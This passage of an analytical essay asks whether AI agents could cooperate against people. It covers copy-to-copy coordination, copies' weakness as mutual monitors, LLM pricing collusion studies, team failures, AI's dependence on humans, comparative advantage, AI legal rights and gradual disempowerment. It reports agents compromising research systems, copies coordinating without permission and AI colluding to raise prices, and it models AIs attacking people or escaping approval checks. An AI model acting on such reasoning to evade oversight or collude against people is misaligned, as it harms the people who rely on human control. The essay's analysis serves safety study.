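Whatever B does, A does better by reporting. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if B reports. B is in the same position, so both report, as the operator wants, and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed silent.

Now suppose B is a copy of A with the same information. A can expect B to reason the same way and make the same choice. If their choices always match, either both stay silent, which is worth 3 to A, or both report, which is worth 1, so A does better by staying silent.

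The match need not be perfect. Let q be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice A makes. A then expects

3q from staying silent, and

q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q from reporting.

Silence is better for A when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If q is 0.95, A expects 2.85 from silence and 1.2 from reporting. If q is 0.6, as it might be for models from different companies, A expects 1.8 from silence and 2.6 from reporting. The operator can also encourage reporting by raising the reward for an agent that reports alone. If that reward is 20 instead of 5, silence is better only when q is above about 0.91. Raising it would not make perfect copies report, because neither ever expects to report alone.

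The argument assumes that A should treat its own choice as evidence of what B will do. Philosophers disagree about this, because A's choice doesn't cause B's. Two copies that consider only the effects of their own choices will also make the same choice, which is to report.

Similar behaviour isn't enough to give models a reason to cooperate either. Suppose two models, A and B, each stay silent 90 percent of the time for unrelated reasons. Their choices will match 82 percent of the time, which is above the threshold, but A's choice gives it no evidence about B's. A would expect 2.7 from silence and 4.6 from reporting. An experimenter who only counted how often the models agree would overestimate their reason to cooperate.

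Shared goals are a separate reason for copies to cooperate. If A values B's result as much as its own, it adds the two numbers in each cell. Joint silence is then worth 6 to A, joint reporting 2, and each mixed outcome 5. A does better by staying silent whatever B does, so it doesn't need to predict B's choice. But two instances of one model don't necessarily share goals in this sense. If each wants to pass its own test, they have the same kind of goal but want different things.

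Copies of the same AI system are poor at checking each other. If five independent critics each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a deceptive plan, the chance that at least one does so is 83 percent, but if all five are copies that respond identically, the chance is still 30 percent.

### Deals between different models

Agents with different goals could still bargain with each other. They would have to divide whatever they won, but each could value its share more than what it gets while people are in charge. Their goals would rule out every such deal only if any gain for one were an equal loss for the other.

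But people can bargain too. If the owners offer either agent more than its expected share for exposing the plan, that agent does better by accepting. The agents' deal also depends on trust, because whichever agent is stronger after the takeover could keep everything, and the weaker one may expect this. Drexler's condition about conflicting goals is therefore useful but not enough by itself. Agents are most likely to leave people out of a deal when they can verify each other's promises but not people's.

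### High prices without an agreement

Pricing experiments show that agents can cooperate without communicating directly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself, but couldn't exchange messages with the other agent. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that they collude or mentioning that the competitor was a machine.

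With unit costs set at 1, firm i sold

qᵢ = 100e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. From this formula we can work out what each firm stood to gain.

| Prices | Profit per period |
|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 each |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 each |
| One charges 1.92 and the other undercuts at 1.66 | 20.0 and 41.2 |

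As in the prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better in a single period by undercutting the other. But these firms compete repeatedly. A firm that undercuts gains about 7 once and then loses about 11 in each later period at competitive prices, so even a short price war makes undercutting unprofitable.

The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The first prompt, which merely repeated the profit goal, led to profits close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower with the second, which mentioned that pricing below a competitor typically increases sales. Agents given the first prompt could already state this when asked, so a small change in emphasis had affected prices. Fish and colleagues report in their August 2026 revision that the main results also hold with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 and when the firms use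 different pricing agents, so the cooperation doesn't depend on the two agents being copies.

The researchers attribute the high prices partly to a fear of price wars. To test this, they reset past runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which shows that the agents act on such sentences. The test is weaker evidence about what raised prices in the original runs, where only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned price wars. The implanted sentences also told the agent to avoid steep price cuts or constant undercutting, so the higher prices are unsurprising.

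Agents can also cooperate by avoiding competition with each other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) used a market with several products, in which firms choose how much of each to supply and the total supply determines the price. The agents divided the market between them.

These cases count as collusion because of their outcome. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes autonomous algorithmic collusion as algorithms producing prices above the competitive level without humans explicitly designing them to collude. Agents can fit that description without planning together. Still, customers pay the same whether or not there was a plan. Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

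### Teams that get in their own way

Holding a price steady requires little organisation, and agents often do badly at work that requires more. Science News describes a Google DeepMind study, posted in late 2025 without peer review, which found that a team of agents often performs worse than one agent alone. Teams did better when they could divide the task into independent parts and when one agent managed the others.

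Deference to experts is a particular weakness. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss problems for four rounds and then vote. They measured a team's shortfall as

(best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

On five tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams of agents scored 6.3 to 41.1 percent lower than their best member. A team that scores 60 when its best member scores 80, for example, is 25 percent lower. Teams still fell short when they were told which member had the most expertise. The agents tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, and they compromised more in larger teams. Earlier research found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

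The voting rule probably made this worse, since an expert with the right answer had to persuade agents who could outvote it. But the same habit of compromise protected teams from sabotage. Performance hardly fell when the researchers told one agent to undermine its team. A lone agent hostile to people might likewise fail to sway a group like this, but so might one that insists on asking a person first.

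Larger groups can also split. Hidenori Tanaka and Elizabeth Pavlova of NTT Research showed each agent a small piece of a hidden flag and had the group work out which country it belonged to. In the laboratory's own account, *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw reports that accuracy peaked at 16 agents and fell as the researchers went up to 128. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right answer, while 64 split into two camps. The flag was France's and the rival answer was Peru, according to Engelland (2026) in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*. Both flags have vertical bands of red and white, so an agent that never sees the blue band can't tell them apart.

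Pavlova attributes the camps to the structure of the large group, in which each agent exchanged views with only a few others and mostly heard from those that already agreed with it. Mixed teams of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone, which gives Drexler's preference for diversity some practical support. As Tanaka told Engelland, "Voting only works if the population is diverse." The peak at 16 comes from one artificial task and shouldn't be taken as a general limit.

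### Which failures will last?

Failures that come from limited ability should fade as models improve. In the flag game, a group did best with GPT-5.4 as manager and GPT-4o agents as observers, and much worse with GPT-4o as manager. Pappu and colleagues' survival-ranking tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are old and small by current standards. Their other tests included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the problem isn't confined to weak models, though newer models have since overtaken those too. Some newer agents can organise themselves, as about 1,200 did on OpenAI's improvised message board.

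The habit of compromise may fade for a different reason. Pappu and colleagues suggest that it could be a by-product of training models to be agreeable. Companies that sell agent teams have a strong incentive to train the agents to defer to whichever member knows most. If this training works, it would make the teams more useful but could remove some of the protection against a persuasive saboteur.

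Better design can fix splits caused by a group's structure, though better models won't necessarily do so. James Zou, one of Pappu's co-authors, built a team called the Virtual Biotech, in which a chief scientist agent directs ten types of specialist and a critic looks for mistakes. Science News reports that the team turned messy records of 55,984 clinical trials into an organised dataset. People designed that hierarchy, and more capable agents may learn to build their own.

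Conflicts between owners are more durable because they don't come from a lack of skill, though skill can make them less fierce. Fish and colleagues cite research on human managers in which those with weaker cognitive skills set lower prices and got into more price wars. If agents follow the same pattern, more capable ones will be better at recognising when rivals can profit together. Relying on incompetence as a lasting defence against collusion would be unwise.

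### From cooperation to opposition

Agents can cooperate well without cooperating against people. The Virtual Biotech's agents worked together on something people wanted. The pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment raised prices at customers' expense, but they were acting for their firms, whose owners might welcome the results. The experiment represented customers only as a demand formula, so the set-up would be the same if the customers were AI systems buying for themselves.

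To cooperate against people, AI agents would need a goal that human control prevents them from reaching, and they would have to value it more than what they gain by serving their owners. Agents with different owners would also have to trust each other enough to give up those gains. Enough agents would have to take part to succeed even if others refused or warned someone. None of the pricing or teamwork studies tests for this combination, because the agents in all of them cooperate on a task that people gave them.

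A modified pricing experiment could come closer to testing whether AI agents would act together against people. Researchers could require a person to approve every price, then let the two agents agree to skip approval in exchange for lower profits at both firms. In a control version, the deal would reduce profits by the same amount but leave approval in place. If the agents accepted the deal only when it removed the human check, they would be giving up their owners' money to escape oversight. Researchers could run the test with copies of one model and then with models from rival companies to see whether similarity makes agents more willing to do this.

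## Do AI systems still need people, and how much protection does that give?

AI agents that could act together against people would have less reason to do so if they needed people for something. People may be useful to an AI system because they can run power stations, make chips, repair machines, exercise judgement and sign contracts. The system's work may also be for people, because its goals refer to what they want.

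Suppose Maria has an AI system that looks after her garden. At first it needs her to dig and to recognise weeds. As its robots and cameras improve, it needs less help, and one day it may need none. But if its goal is a garden that Maria likes, it can't succeed without her, however capable it becomes.

This protection doesn't weaken as the system becomes more capable, but it exists only if the developers succeeded in giving the system that goal. A system that learned to seek Maria's praise might get more of it by manipulating her than by gardening. Even a system with the right goal might plant roses without asking her if it can predict that she would choose them, so it also has to care that she gets to decide. The goal also covers only Maria, and an AI system that faithfully serves its owner can still treat everybody else, including her neighbour, as dispensable.

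A very powerful system could keep people alive with a small share of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A system that cared about people even slightly could easily spare that energy, but one that didn't care at all would have no reason to.

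### How much AI work still depends on people

The best current figures on people's usefulness are about AI research, and most come from the companies doing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than total human labour. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the count. The figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out.

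The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Anthropic, for its part, says that Claude now writes at least 80 percent of its code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recalls that in the chatbot years staff copied short snippets of code out of a chat window, whereas agents now write entire files. People have become the slow part of the process, because they can't review the code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a job can speed up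 the whole. If people's share of the original working time is h, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / [h + (1 − h)/s].

If human review took 20 percent of the time a job takes and AI did everything else ten times faster, the job would go about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could only make it five times faster. People are therefore still essential in such a job, but a company has a strong reason to automate their review because it limits how fast the job can go.

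Judgement about safety may not stay a human speciality either. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a test in which an automated researcher closed an average of 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules closed 20 percent. The people were scored on the benchmarks their methods had trained against, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether either side's fixes would work elsewhere.

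Outside checks are scarcer. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its models were used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys poorly. METR added that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A company could therefore still need its researchers while moving too fast for them to keep control.

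The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures Anthropic considers possible. Progress might stall, people might keep setting the direction while AI does far more of the work, or AI systems might build their successors entirely by themselves. Anthropic places itself in the second, where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more.

Outside research, AI systems depend on people for nearly everything physical and legal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein point out that humans own all the computers and that an AI system can't make an enforceable contract. People are still far better at most work with awkward physical objects, such as folding laundry, though Salib and Goldstein don't expect this advantage to last very long.

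People's control of the computers had practical effects this summer. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its training ran on, and reinforcement learning fell sharply. But keeping computers idle is harder than switching them off. When OpenAI restricted work on a new model called Astra in August, Astra's share of the computing fell by 59 percent within a week, and other models took up about 85 percent of what it lost.

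An AI system that needs people's work doesn't necessarily need them to be free. It could pay them, but if it had enough power it could also force them to work.

### Trade with a much better worker

Some economists expect people to stay useful even after AI systems surpass them at every task. Their argument rests on comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Suppose an AI and a person can produce the following:

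| | Reports in an hour | Meals in an hour | What one meal costs to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 reports |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 reports |

The AI is better at both, but for each meal it cooks, it gives up two reports it could have written in that time. Suppose the person and the AI trade at one report per meal. The person cooks for an hour and exchanges five meals for five reports, instead of writing one report in that hour. Cooking five meals itself would have taken the AI a tenth of an hour, in which it could have written ten reports. It gives the person five reports instead, so it is five reports better off. Any rate between 0.2 and 2 reports per meal benefits both.

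This logic still applies if the AI gets smarter. If it could write 10,000 reports an hour but still cook only 50 meals, it would give up 200 reports for each meal it cooked, so it could pay a cook far more. This holds as long as its time, or whatever it runs on, stays scarce. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues on this basis that limited computing power will force machines to specialise and leave people the work that depends on judgement and physical presence.

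But the example left out the land, energy and food that the cook needs, some of which an AI might also use. Suppose the resources that support the person for an hour could instead run the AI for 0.2 hours. In that time the AI would cook ten meals, compared with the person's five. Or it would write 20 reports, compared with the five it gained by trading with the person. An AI that cares only about output would do better by taking the resources, even though it would lose the cook.

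Even if the law forbids theft, the person may not earn enough to live on. An hour of cooking is worth at most ten reports to the AI, because above that price it would cook for itself. The resources that keep the cook alive for that hour are worth 20 reports. If AI systems can bid for land and energy, they will push the cost of living above anything the person can earn. More generally, if an hour of the person's upkeep could run the AI for k hours, it is worth 100 × k reports, and a wage can cover it only when k is below 0.1. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same objection. The principle of comparative advantage shows that there is always something people should do to maximise total output, but it doesn't guarantee that they can live on the pay.

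Yudkowsky's examples are horses, which lost their jobs to engines, and Native Americans, whose land was worth more to European settlers than trade with them. He argues that the textbook arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* attributes the problem to a different assumption, that each party can refuse to trade. In Ricardo's model, a country that dislikes the terms can support itself instead, but horses could not. If England had conquered Portugal, it would still have made sense for each country to produce what it was relatively good at, but England could have kept all the wine.

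A reader of that post objected that horses did not disappear. By his figures, the number in the United States fell by about three-quarters, from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, and has since risen to about 6.65 million. His explanation is that people enjoy riding. The remaining horses mostly exist because people care about having them, which is the kind of protection Maria gets from her gardener.

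*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives three reasons to think people will do better than horses did: people and AI aren't perfect substitutes, people can use new technology to become more productive, and people own the AI systems and will spend some of the proceeds on each other's work. The third reason holds as long as people keep their ownership. The protection then comes from courts, police and AI systems that respect property, rather than from comparative advantage.

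Whether trade continues also depends on which resource runs short. Salib and Goldstein note that people don't need specialised chips to live. If chips are what limit an AI, supporting a person uses almost nothing it values, so k is close to zero and trade can continue indefinitely. If energy is the limit, people compete with the AI directly. If we count only the 100 watts a human body uses, k would be 0.2 for an AI that used 500 watts. The real figure would be higher, because growing and delivering food takes far more energy than the food contains. Salib and Goldstein concede that an energy-limited AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

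Yudkowsky doesn't expect abundance to protect people. A system that left Earth its sunlight and captured the rest of the Sun's output would give up about the same share as $77 is of a $170 billion fortune, but he says a billionaire won't hand over $77 for a purpose he doesn't share. He answers the objection that an AI might be content with less by arguing that a company would consider an unambitious system a failure and build a more driven one. That explains why companies will want persistent AI, but it is weaker support for the claim that an AI would want all the sunlight, since a system can work tirelessly on a task its users set and want nothing once the task is done.

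### Could legal rights make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein think the law could keep trade more attractive than conflict. Today a company may switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, so a capable AI with such goals has reason to resist, which in turn gives people reason to strike first. They represent this with made-up payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
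| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. Promising not to shut it down wouldn't help either, since people could break the promise whenever keeping it went against their interests. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument, adds that a peace based on such a promise could collapse after a slight change in the balance of power. A treaty not to fight would be no better, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it.

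Their proposal would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. An AI could then earn computing time by developing a vaccine, and a court could enforce each small deal. In the model, each successful exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. Fines could also deter an AI that owns property.

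The result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein allow. They leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less, and say that including it would simply require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth only a fraction d of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than

3 / (1 − d).

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If either side thinks each exchange has more than a 0.06 percent chance of being the last, no number of exchanges is enough. With daily trades, that is roughly a 20 percent chance each year that trade will end, and nervous governments might well put the chance higher.

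Trust is also still a problem, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Let V be the value of lasting trade and p the chance that the other side will trade peacefully. Trading is the better choice when

pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 1,000/(V − 4,000). If lasting trade is worth 6,000, each side has to be more than 50 percent confident in the other. If it is worth 10,000, about 17 percent is enough. Rights could make peace stable once both sides expect it, but they don't create the expectation.

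Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This may not apply to AI systems, which, unlike people, could copy themselves overnight. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to reproduce or improve themselves, and they accept that property and contracts might no longer keep people safe if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves. That is a serious concession, because copies of one model have already coordinated without permission.

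AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, raises other difficulties. One is whether companies could profitably build AIs with rights, since a developer that pays for training has little reason to let the system keep its earnings. Another is what counts as one AI. If 1,000 instances of a model share a bank account and one of them breaks a contract, a court would have to decide whether to punish that instance, all 1,000 or the next version, which may have different goals.

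### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seeking power or deciding that humans are unnecessary. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them by voting, shopping and striking, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. If AI took over that work, these systems would no longer depend on people, and people would have less power to steer them.

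The process would begin with ordinary decisions. A firm replaces staff with agents because they are cheaper, and its competitors have to do the same. Suppose a supermarket's agent arranges deliveries with a farm's agent, a bank's agent finances them and a regulator's agent inspects the records. Each does what its owner asked. A shopper who objects to the result has to find a person who understands the arrangement and can afford to change it. Some models have shown a preference for machine-written offers, and agents with that preference would push people out faster.

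People could lose influence if their share of spending falls. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so firms mostly produce what people want. People who no longer earn wages have less say over what gets made. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people could lose this influence even while everybody gets richer. Suppose people direct 95 percent of all spending and AI systems direct 5 percent. If people's spending grows by 3 percent a year and the AI systems' spending by 15 percent, after 30 years people spend 2.4 times as much as before, but their share has fallen to 41 percent. In a worse case, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy.

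Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and each role gives people some leverage. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, so the comparison supports only a tendency.

The paper's argument about culture is the most relevant to what agents tell each other. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out. If AI systems can pass ideas on without people, an ideology hostile to people no longer has that limit. The paper's early example of an idea that suits machines is Sydney, the volatile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few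 lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. This shows how a pattern can spread through training data, although it still relied on people who found Sydney fascinating and wrote about it.

### Would people notice and stop it?

People who saw this coming could try to use one institution to correct another, for instance by having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. They also argue that companies that profit from replacing people would use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

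Others point out that earlier machines destroyed jobs and created better ones. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the thinking around those tasks, whereas AI may take over the thinking too. This is a prediction about future systems. Workers' share of national income, which they cite, has stayed close to 60 percent for over a century, so by that measure this shift had not begun when they wrote.

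*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and similar ones for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That loss of influence could itself interrupt AI's progress. Millions of people without work might elect a government that restricts AI, or unrest might disrupt the supply of chips and power. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that any country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. That pressure is real, but rival countries can also fight or sign treaties, so a smooth decline is less certain than their account suggests.

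It is less clear whether well-aligned AI would prevent this. If every AI cared about what people want, and people want to stay in charge, the AIs should warn them and help them coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI isn't enough, because every agent can follow its own instructions while the system as a whole drifts away from human interests. Both claims can be true. A supermarket's agent might warn its owner that cutting out human buyers will eventually leave everyone with less control, and the owner might agree but do it anyway because a competitor will. The warning helps only if competing owners can make a binding agreement.

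For the same reason, finding and stopping a dangerous AI would not be enough to prevent this outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the work would have to come after the AI is built, in managing how society adopts it and ensuring people can meet their needs.

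Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking this process with measures such as AI's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money they spend without supervision. OpenAI's breakdown of what its agents do is an early example of this kind of measurement inside one company, and it shows very little planning by agents so far. OpenAI used categories from Epoch AI, an outside research group, but it sorted its own data and published the results itself.
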